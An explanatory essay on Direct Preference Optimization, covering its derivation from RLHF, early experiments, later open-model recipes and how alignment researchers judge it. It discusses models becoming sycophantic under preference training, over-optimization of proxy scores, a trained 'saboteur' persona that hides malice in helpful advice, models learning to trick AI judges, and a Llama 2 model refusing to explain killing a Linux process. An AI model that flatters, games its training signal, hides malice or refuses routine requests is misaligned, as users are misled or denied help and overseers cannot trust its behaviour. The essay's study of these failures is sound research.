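# How Alignment Researchers Read the Significance of Direct Preference Optimization

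## How DPO works and what its authors found

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford, proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that helped turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers of open models adopted DPO within months. For researchers who worry about far more capable systems, the significance of that success, if any, depends largely on which parts of RLHF DPO changes and which it keeps.

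### RLHF in three steps

RLHF exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes comparisons between answers as a proxy for such a formula. Before RLHF begins, developers usually train the model on examples of good answers. They then keep a frozen copy of the trained model, called the reference model.

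The first step is to collect preference pairs. The model writes two answers to a prompt and a rater picks one. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt is a request for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen answer is an explanation of how air scatters short wavelengths of light, and the rejected one is a vague statement that it is "basically just physics".

Next, developers fit a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

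$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 points has a 95% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". It makes the strong assumption that one hidden score per answer lies behind all the raters' choices.

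In the third step, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) shifts the policy towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. Without it, the policy could drift towards strange text that the reward model can't score reliably, or produce only a few high-scoring answers. This step requires several large networks and constant text generation during training, and Rafailov and colleagues describe the process as complex and often unstable.

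### From the RLHF objective to a single loss

DPO keeps the preference pairs and merges the other two steps into one. The derivation starts from the quantity that the third step of RLHF maximises:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The policy is π and the reference model is π_ref. The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages log(π/π_ref) over those answers. The divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they become more different. Beta (β) sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

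This problem has an exact solution, which earlier work in reinforcement learning had already supplied. Dividing by β and folding both terms into one logarithm turns the maximisation into a matching problem, where the policy has to come as close as it can to the reference model reweighted by reward. The closest it can come is to be identical:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

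Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and one scores a point higher than the other. The best policy splits them 73 to 27 with β at 1, and 88 to 12 with β at 0.5. The term Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. It also makes the formula hard to use directly, because computing it means summing over every text the model could write.

The third move is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

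$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Given the best policy for a reward, we can therefore work out the reward itself, except for the term containing Z(x). The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is high when the policy gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model does.

Finally, this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. That formula uses only the difference between two scores, both answers belong to the same prompt, and so both carry the same β log Z(x), which cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a language model computes anyway. Replacing the ideal policy with the one in training, π_θ, and looking for the parameters θ that make the raters' recorded choices most probable, yields the DPO loss, which for a single preference pair is

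$$\mathrm{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here y_w is the chosen ("winning") answer, y_l is the rejected ("losing") one, and s(y) is the implicit reward that the policy being trained gives to an answer y. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the pairs in the dataset. The minus sign makes the loss smaller when the raters' choices have a higher probability.

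Rafailov and colleagues prove that restricting the reward to this log-ratio form loses no generality. Two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Every family of such rewards contains exactly one member of the log-ratio form, provided the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. This is why the paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Lambert says in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that people often misunderstand this point. DPO removes the separate reward model, but it still fits a reward to the raters' choices, and the policy itself represents that reward.

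ICLR Blogposts' *RLHF without RL* points out that the third step of RLHF gathers no new human judgments. The policy writes fresh answers, and a reward model fitted to the old comparisons scores them, so all the information about human preferences was in the dataset from the start. This makes it less surprising that a classification-style loss can stand in for reinforcement learning, but it leaves open whether training on fresh answers helps a real model with limited data, which later comparisons with PPO would test.

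### A worked example

In an example with one preference pair and β at 0.1, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and both give each answer a log-probability of −42. That is less than one chance in a billion billion, which is normal because any particular string of words is unlikely. Only the ratios between the two models' probabilities matter. Before training, these ratios are 1, so both implicit rewards are zero, the modelled probability of the rater's choice is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

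After some training the chosen answer's log-probability has risen to −40 and the rejected answer's has fallen to −45. The implicit rewards are now

- chosen: 0.1 × (−40 + 42) = 0.2
- rejected: 0.1 × (−45 + 42) = −0.3

The margin between them is 0.5. The logistic function turns that into a probability of 0.62, and the loss drops to 0.474.

With β at 0.5, the same shift would have produced a margin of 2.5, a probability of 0.92 and a loss of only 0.079. A larger β keeps the policy near the reference model because a smaller shift is enough to fit the preference data.

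The size of each correction depends on how wrong the implicit reward still is. In the example, the weight on the pair starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.38 as the margin grows. If the policy had ranked the two answers the wrong way round by the same margin, the weight would have been 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important. When they tried a cruder method that raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one without the weighting, the summaries degenerated into repeating the word "when".

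The loss also has a drawback: it can fall even when the policy becomes less likely to give the answer that the rater liked. If the chosen answer had fallen to −43 and the rejected one had fallen further, to −48, the margin would again be 0.5 and the loss again 0.474. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* that the chosen answer's probability can drift down this way in real training runs.

### The 2023 experiments

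Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models that were small even at the time, with at most 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

In the cleanest test, GPT-2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019, had to continue the opening words of IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier stood in for the human rater, so the true reward was known, which it never is in ordinary use. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and built six preference pairs from each set. Across 22 training runs, they plotted reward against distance from the reference model. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every distance, even against a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. Since both methods have the same objective and this version of PPO had better information, the last result makes more sense as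 evidence that PPO optimised badly in these runs than as evidence that DPO has a better objective.

For summarization, they trained GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, on Reddit posts and an existing set of human preferences known as TL;DR. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of its comparisons and PPO about 57%, each at temperature 0, where a model always takes its most probable next word. Both figures are win rates against the human summaries, not against the other method. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate fell sharply and DPO's fell much less.

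Human judges also compared the two methods directly, and preferred DPO's summaries (at temperature 0.25) to PPO's (at temperature 0) 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions asked for concise summaries, and 47% when they did not. The researchers reasonably used the concise wording for their main results because it tracked human judgment better. Without it, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Still, a lead of four points over an even split looks thin when changing the judge's instructions can move a result by seven points, and when human raters agreed with one another on only 65% of the pairs.

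The gap was wider on news articles, which neither model had trained on. DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO beat them 26%.

The dialogue test used Pythia-2.8B, another open model, and 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had collected to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the model's replies with the ones that raters had preferred in the dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on those replies, and it matched or beat a more compute-intensive method that generates 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The researchers used the 128-answer method as a substitute for PPO because they could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base Pythia model.

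ICLR Blogposts called these original experiments "not very convincing" because of their scale, which seems right if they are taken as evidence that DPO is better than PPO. They do show that a loss function of a few lines of code, with almost no tuning, could do roughly the job of a pipeline that many groups were struggling to run. The paper left open how DPO would perform on much larger models and on unfamiliar inputs, and whether a slight decline late in the dialogue training was due to over-optimization, in which further training improves the proxy score while true quality stalls or falls.

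### Two senses of "alignment"

In all three tasks, success meant producing text that a judge preferred. Whether that counts as progress on alignment depends on what "alignment" means, and people use the word in at least two ways.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace the phrase "AI alignment" to research from around 2016 on the risks of very advanced AI. In that work, a system is misaligned if it works towards outcomes that people do not want, and the fear is that a capable enough system would do so covertly. The paper calls the corresponding goal "Takeover Avoidance". OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described models that give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as not aligned with their users. In this second meaning, "Alignment as Fine-Tuning", a model is aligned if its observable behaviour is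 what users or developers want. A third family of meanings concerns AI's effects on society. The first two goals can conflict, because training a model to produce reasoning that looks acceptable may leave the unwanted behaviour in place and teach the model to conceal it.

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, has tried to separate the technical problem of alignment from its commercial uses. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Christiano defines the problem as building systems that try to do what their designers want, and cares about it mainly because of a risk of catastrophe, estimated at 10–20%. Christiano considers making chatbots inoffensive one application, useful as a test bed, but worries that people who dislike the result will turn against alignment itself. Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, accepts that worry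 but rejects the idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on present systems.

Others doubt that the test bed is very informative. Dai, in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, argues that RLHF is almost perfectly suited to building a product people will pay for, which is a different problem from preventing disaster. *Safetywashing* (2024) makes a similar point about what it calls "business alignment", arguing that current practice reduces human values to preferences, and then to preferences about tasks such as code completion and copy editing. It also reports that chat models' scores on human-preference benchmarks correlate closely with their general capabilities, so a better score may reflect a more capable model as much as a better-aligned one.

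These complaints concern RLHF and preference training in general. Few safety writers discuss DPO by name, and a criticism of RLHF applies to DPO only if the two methods share the feature being criticized. But much of the disagreement over DPO's significance comes from the same ambiguity in the word "alignment". People who use it to mean well-behaved assistants will see a simpler way to satisfy raters as a clear advance, while those who use it to mean the goals of highly capable systems will question whether a 61% win rate on Reddit summaries is relevant.

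Alignment researchers interpret the significance of DPO in three ways. The first is that DPO is a sign that alignment training is getting cheaper, so many more developers can do it. The second is that DPO pursues the same objective as RLHF more directly and therefore has the same limits. The third is that, with no separate reward model to build and inspect, the important choices are now who or what wrote the answers in a fixed set of preference pairs, and who or what judged them.

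## DPO as evidence that alignment training is getting cheaper

The claim that preference training has become cheaper is the easiest of these readings to check, because developers of open models publish their code, hardware and training times.

### Where the savings arise

DPO is cheaper because it drops the separate reward model and the loop in which the policy generates new answers to be scored. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a training step that only computes the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for answers already in the dataset, then updates the policy.

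In *Lecture 6*, Lambert fits the core of the loss into four lines of code. He also points out that because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its probabilities for the whole dataset once, store them and unload the model, which cuts peak memory by about half. Rafailov and colleagues expected users to save on labelling as well, by reusing public preference datasets, but that saving isn't specific to DPO because a reward model can learn from the same data.

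Lambert treats accessibility as the main reason DPO mattered. In May 2023, most open models that people called "aligned" had been trained only on examples of good answers. DPO fitted into existing training code, so the developers of these models could start experimenting with preferences.

The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng wrote the letter *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute* a few weeks after the conference that published DPO. He thought DPO made it obvious that universities can still do leading research on language models without the computing resources of large companies. His claim is about inventing a method, which for DPO took some algebra and experiments on small models. Training a large model with DPO still takes a lot of hardware.

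### Zephyr and Tülu 2

For several months hardly anyone got impressive results from DPO. Lambert says people didn't find suitable data and settings until about the autumn of 2023.

The first DPO-trained model to attract wide attention was Zephyr-beta, which a team at the AI company Hugging Face built from Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Tunstall and colleagues first trained it on about 200,000 filtered dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They then built preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four different models and ratings from GPT-4. They used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one, without any human annotation. Their training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or at most about 64 GPU-hours.

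Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. Llama 2-Chat, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained with RLHF on a great deal of human feedback, scored 6.86. Mistral's own chat version of Zephyr's base model had already scored 6.84, so the base model, not DPO, explains much of how Zephyr could compete with a larger model. Zephyr was also much worse than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding.

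*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that DPO could work on large models. The team applied it to Tülu 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 2. They copied Zephyr's preference data and settings, including a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 600 times smaller than the usual default given by Lambert, who worked on both projects. In Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, he recalls that the first 70-billion-parameter run succeeded. The run was simple to set up, but it took about seven days on a 512-core cluster of Google's TPU chips, which was far beyond most university budgets.

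Ivison and colleagues tested each model before and after DPO. AlpacaEval measures the percentage of a model's answers that GPT-4 picks over those of an older OpenAI model, and TydiQA tests question answering in many languages.

| Model size | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9 → 85.1 | 6.30 → 6.27 | 46.4 → 44.5 |
| 13 billion | 78.9 → 89.5 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 53.2 → 39.7 |
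| 70 billion | 86.6 → 95.1 | 7.49 → 7.89 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

For the largest model, the first pass through the data added about 5 points on AlpacaEval and the second about 4, while the third added very little. Scores for factual knowledge, mathematics and coding moved only slightly. Multilingual scores fell sharply at the two larger sizes, pulling the 70-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks down from 73.8 to 72.1. Ivison and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, which was mostly English, and suggest that adding other languages would help. If so, the dataset caused the drop rather than DPO's loss function, but developers who use a public dataset still take on its gaps.

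### Data, settings and a shared judge

Lambert has been careful not to give the loss function too much credit. The December 2023 Interconnects post *Do we need RL for RLHF?* attributes the success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to their data and the search for good settings. The timing supports this, since the loss function had been public since May and it was the way people used it that had changed by the autumn.

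Other early comparisons went against DPO but were inconclusive. The team behind Starling, another 7-billion-parameter model, saw no significant improvement from DPO and instead used online reinforcement learning, in which the policy trains on its own fresh answers. Their starting model had already received a different kind of preference training, which may have left DPO less to improve. Nvidia found a slight advantage for PPO, but used a DPO learning rate 18 times Zephyr's. Zephyr's rate was not the best for every model, though. When the Allen Institute's team tried five learning rates for a later model, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the best was 2 × 10⁻⁶, four times Zephyr's.

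The scores are also questionable because GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback answers used to train the models and then judged the models on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Lambert suggests that this could be a form of contamination that is hard to measure. Part of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect a closer match to GPT-4's preferences. Length may also account for some of it, since automated judges tend to favour longer answers and DPO made the largest Tülu 2 model's answers about 40% longer on average. The smallest model gained 11 points on AlpacaEval but none on MT-Bench, which would be surprising if its answers had become much better in general.

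None of this undermines the claim about cost. If data and settings matter most, developers need to try many of them, and a method that makes each attempt easier is useful even if its loss offers no special advantage.

### DPO in current models

Developers still use DPO and its variants, though often for a different purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later model family from the Allen Institute, treats preference training as a way to gain capabilities that a model can't get by imitating good answers. It relies on delta learning, the idea that the size of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than the quality of either answer. Answers that no longer help a model as examples to copy can still help when paired with much worse ones.

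Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a similar recipe for a 3-billion-parameter model. For the reasoning data, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The team used Anchored Preference Optimization, a DPO variant that it found more stable. Performance on long documents dropped, mostly because of an earlier training stage, and the team fixed this by blending in an older copy of the model. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of losses, including a version of DPO, that divide each answer's implicit reward by the answer's length. Lambert says a final round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) follows, in which an automatic checker such as a test suite supplies the reward.

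Nvidia, a developer with more resources, did not use DPO in the main pipeline described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). It followed supervised training with RLVR, RLHF and then more RLVR. For the RLHF stage, Nvidia trained a 235-billion-parameter reward model to score answers from a policy with about 30 billion parameters. The policy generated 16 answers to every prompt. DPO was meant to replace this compute-intensive process, which Nvidia ran at a much larger scale. The report mentions DPO only in an appendix, which describes an experiment that used about 50,000 pairs to try to stop the model from inventing tools.

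In his lecture, Lambert credits Nemotron 3 with Mixed Preference Optimization, which combines DPO with a loss that classifies single answers as good or bad. Nvidia describes the method in a later report, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), on a model that also handles images, audio and video. The method is the first of five stages in that report, and the other four are reinforcement learning. The labels in the preference data record whether an answer was correct, so they need not reflect anyone's preferences.

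Lambert concluded in 2026 that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. It works well in recipes that mix training data from many teacher models, as Olmo's does, but most labs have the engineers to run other methods with higher peak performance. The published recipes are consistent with his conclusion, though they come from open developers and are only indirect evidence about the leading closed labs. Cheaper training has mattered most to groups that couldn't have run the full pipeline.

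### Cheaper training and safety

Even when preference training gets cheaper, developers still choose what to train for. Tunstall and colleagues said they aimed for helpfulness and did not consider whether Zephyr gave harmful answers or illegal advice. The consequences appear in the Tülu 2 paper, which tested several models on ToxiGen, a set of prompts designed to draw out hateful text. An automatic classifier judged 64% of Zephyr's responses toxic. For the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, the figure was 7% before DPO and 0.5% after. Both teams used the same preference dataset and nearly the same DPO settings. To explain the difference, Lambert points to the earlier stage of training, where Zephyr's developers removed many dialogues in which the assistant declined or said it had no opinions.

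Cheap preference training can also support alignment research directly. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) studied how developers shape an assistant's personality and apparent values, which large AI companies do routinely but publish few details about. The researchers gave each of three open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that puts the flourishing of humanity first. Each persona had a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements.

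A larger model that was given the constitution generated the chosen answers, and the model being trained generated the rejected ones without it. The researchers then ran DPO with β at 0.1, updating only a small set of added parameters. In a second stage, each model generated 12,000 reflections and conversations with itself in its new character, and was trained to imitate them.

To test how deep the change went, Maiya and colleagues showed each trained model a reply from its original, untrained version and asked it to continue. A classifier then predicted the persona from the continuation. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 after DPO alone and from 0.86 to 0.95 after both stages. DPO alone therefore instilled much of the character, and the imitation stage made it much harder to dislodge. An AI judge also rated the fully trained models' answers more coherent than those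 of the DPO-only versions in 75% to 88% of comparisons. Maiya and colleagues warn that relying on AI judges could introduce bias, and they didn't compare DPO with reinforcement learning, which they say could replace DPO in this pipeline. Their results therefore support DPO as a convenient research tool but don't show that it is the best way to instil values.

One of the 11 personas was a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. The method worked on it too, and the researchers restricted access to its weights. Anyone who holds a model's weights can benefit from the savings DPO brings, whatever their aims.

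Before DPO existed, researchers had argued both sides of whether easier preference training is good for safety overall. In early 2023 Christiano defended the original work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano writes that before 2017 most machine learning researchers thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took little interest in what would go wrong once it worked. Building the basic method made it possible to study those failures and supplied parts for more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.

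The main objection is that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, and so brings dangerous capabilities closer. Christiano replied that imitating good answers works nearly as well, that companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and that holding it back would only lead to more sudden progress later. He roughly guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language model training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. One critic answered that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's release was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought the chat format and easy public access mattered far more than RLHF.

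Parts of this argument apply poorly to DPO. Christiano could credit RLHF research with showing that training on human judgments was practical, but ChatGPT had made that clear before DPO appeared, so DPO doesn't deserve the same credit. The objection seems to apply better, since Zephyr's developers set safety aside and Olmo 3's developers describe their DPO stage as a source of capability. But the objection mostly concerns the most advanced systems, and DPO has probably done little to speed those up if Lambert is right that well-funded labs get better results from other methods. Most of the added capability has gone to smaller open models, which are also the ones that outside safety researchers can train and examine in detail.

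## DPO as the same objective with the same limits

DPO takes less compute than RLHF, but that doesn't affect whether the training objective describes what people want, a question researchers call outer alignment. DPO is derived from the RLHF objective, and under the same assumptions both methods have the same optimal policy. If the objective is wrong, DPO therefore has the same fault as RLHF, and optimizing better only brings the model closer to the wrong target.

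### When raters prefer a flattering falsehood

Suppose a user shares a business plan with a serious flaw and asks for an opinion. One possible answer is an honest warning and the other is false reassurance. Raters prefer the reassurance 70% of the time, and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two rewards has to be

$$r_{\text{false}} - r_{\text{true}} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = \ln\frac{7}{3} \approx 0.85$$

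The ideal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). Since the two answers start out equal, only the rewards matter:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{false})}{\pi^{*}(\text{true})} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{0.85}{\beta}\Big) = \Big(\frac{7}{3}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 1, the policy would match the raters' 7 to 3 preference for the falsehood, but with β at 0.1 the exponent is 10 and the odds rise to about 4,800 to 1, which makes the falsehood nearly certain.

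PPO approaches this ratio using a reward model that scores the false reassurance 0.85 points higher, while DPO approaches it by fitting the labels. If 70 of 100 labels favour the false reassurance, the average loss is lowest when the modelled probability of that choice is 0.7, which requires a margin of 0.85 between the implicit rewards. Dividing that margin by β gives log-odds of 8.5, the same 4,800 to 1. A badly tuned PPO run might stall at 50 to 1, and the resulting model would be more honest here because it would give the false reassurance less often.

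The reference model offers some protection. If it had favoured the truth by 99 to 1, the ideal policy would favour the falsehood by only 48 to 1. The mathematics is the same for true and false answers, so if 70% of raters had preferred the warning, the policy would favour the warning by 4,800 to 1.

The 70% figure is invented, but *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's views, and that they sometimes choose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. A sycophantic answer agrees with users or tells them what they want to hear, even when it is false.

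*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of the example. Optimization increases sycophancy exactly when the reference model's agreeable answers tend to get larger weights exp(r/β) than its other answers. Optimization amplifies a bias already in the reward but doesn't create one.

To measure how common the bias is, they added a mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they sampled several answers and kept the best-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than the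 same model before PPO. They didn't test DPO, but their theorem concerns the ideal policy that RLHF and DPO share, so it should apply to DPO to the extent that real training approaches that policy.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops the amplification, which is a penalty on answers that agree with a false belief. In the business-plan example, a penalty of 0.85 would cancel the gap and return the policy to 50-50. The model would then be no more sycophantic or truthful than the reference model. The method needs a reliable detector of such agreement and a score from which to subtract the penalty. PPO has such a score, but a developer using DPO would have to build the correction into the loss or the data.

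### Where a single score breaks down

The example so far assumes that one score per answer explains the raters' choices. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that RLHF relies on two approximations. The first is that scores can stand in for choices between pairs. The second is that a reward model fitted to old answers stays accurate on the new ones that the policy writes. They argue that DPO avoids the second approximation by bypassing the reward model, but still depends heavily on the first.

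Scores can't represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer a brief answer to a detailed one, two-thirds prefer the detailed one to a funny one, and two-thirds prefer the funny one to the brief one. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair instead of the actual two-thirds majority. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) notes that real preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model and lists several methods that try to do without it.

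Azar and colleagues are more concerned about unanimous choices. If every rater prefers one answer to another, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite gap between their rewards. The ideal policy then never gives the losing answer, whatever the value of β, so the penalty that should keep the policy near the reference model stops working. Small samples can also make preferences look unanimous when they aren't. If 70% of raters prefer an answer, three raters chosen at random will all pick it about a third of the time.

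RLHF has a partly accidental safeguard that keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Developers usually regularize the reward model, so it underfits the preference labels and never gives infinite scores. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so its practical limits may be worse than those of RLHF in this respect, even though the two methods have the same ideal policy in theory.

The alternative that Azar and colleagues propose, called IPO, maximises the probability that raters prefer the policy's answers, which can't exceed 1, instead of a score that can grow forever. For the two answers about the business plan, with β at 0.1 and each answer equally common in the data, the ideal odds in favour of the falsehood are:

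| Raters who prefer the falsehood | RLHF and DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.4 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 70% | 4,800 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 100% | no limit | 148 to 1 |

IPO still favours the falsehood, though much less strongly than DPO at the same β, and a smaller β would increase the odds in the falsehood's favour. IPO guards against overconfidence in the labels but doesn't correct wrong ones. The difference between IPO and DPO may also be small in practice. Interconnects reported in December 2023 that Archit Sharma, one of DPO's inventors, had compared the two methods on Anthropic's dialogue data and found similar win rates.

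### Over-optimization without a reward model

Even a roughly correct target can mislead if training pushes too hard towards it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in classic RLHF. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters and label 100,000 comparisons. They fitted smaller reward models to those labels and optimised policies against the smaller models. The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score R followed the formula

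$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and a and b are constants fitted to each setup. The first term in the bracket is the early benefit of optimization, and the second is the growing cost of exploiting the small model's mistakes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO has this problem too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. The team, which included two of DPO's inventors, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three methods: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops pushing two answers apart once the margin between them is large enough. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries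 with those in the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell as models moved further from the reference model. Runs with more freedom to move away typically did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data and then got worse. The smallest models drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately. The largest were less prone to decline, and with IPO they showed little or none. Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted these curves well, with win rates in place of the gold score, though a simple quadratic in d did about as well. These results make it more likely that the slight late decline in DPO's original dialogue test was over-optimization too.

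Length was an obvious possible explanation, because DPO tends to exaggerate raters' preference for long answers. But the hump remained when the researchers added a correction for length. The usual training statistics were also little help in finding the peak, because DPO's loss and its implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers had little or no relationship with the win rate.

The cause seems to differ from the one in RLHF, where the reward model gives high scores to strange new text. A preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, and the DPO loss leaves the rest largely unconstrained. In the simplest case that Rafailov and colleagues describe, a prompt has three possible answers. One rater prefers the first to the second, another has the opposite preference, and nobody rates the third. A policy can minimise the loss by splitting its probability evenly between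 the first two answers or by putting nearly all of it on the third. In a toy experiment with a single preference pair, all three training methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

In his lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones, by the same measure. An over-optimized model improves by that measure even on new examples, but a better score no longer means it is closer to the true goal. The decline under DPO looks like a mixture of the two. Broader data might help with answers that nobody has rated, but it can't fix the bias in the business-plan example, where a million more labels from the same raters would only estimate the 70% more precisely.

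The experiments stop at 6.9 billion parameters because the researchers lacked the computing power to go further, and GPT-4's judgments are only a proxy for quality. Still, the experiments show that removing the reward model does not remove over-optimization.

### The gap that DPO closes

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, treat the problem as part of a wider one they call objective mismatch. In RLHF, developers build the reward model, the policy and the evaluation tests separately, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others, though people tend to assume it does. A policy can earn more reward without becoming more useful, and a reward model can agree well with held-out labels without reflecting what users need. In practice, even that agreement is only about 60–75%. They cite the example of a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a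 Linux process, a routine way to stop a program.

DPO reduces the mismatch between the reward and the policy by tying them together. Lambert and Calandra argue that the problems of choosing preference data and evaluating models remain, and that merging the reward and the policy makes it harder to study either one alone. The over-optimization results suggest that DPO doesn't fully close the gap between them either. Although the policy and the implicit reward are the same network, better accuracy at ranking answers was not accompanied by better writing.

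### Training for approval

When alignment researchers write about today's training methods, they often treat RLHF and DPO as one thing. In 2026 Steven Byrnes proposed that each kind of training signal produces its own kind of misbehaviour. Imitating human text gives a model human vices. Automatic checkers, as in RLVR, encourage it to satisfy the letter of a test by any means. Approval from another AI encourages it to try to trick that AI. He groups RLHF and DPO together because both train for human approval, and their typical failure is sycophancy. Byrnes worries less about today's flattery than about a time when people ask AI systems questions so hard that they can't judge the answers.

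The grouping is right about the objective, but a DPO model's row depends on where its labels come from rather than the loss function. GPT-4 rated the answers that trained Zephyr and Tülu 2, so by Byrnes's logic those DPO models belong with models trained for another AI's approval. Nvidia's preference pairs for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni record whether an answer was correct, so its DPO-style stage is closer to RLVR.

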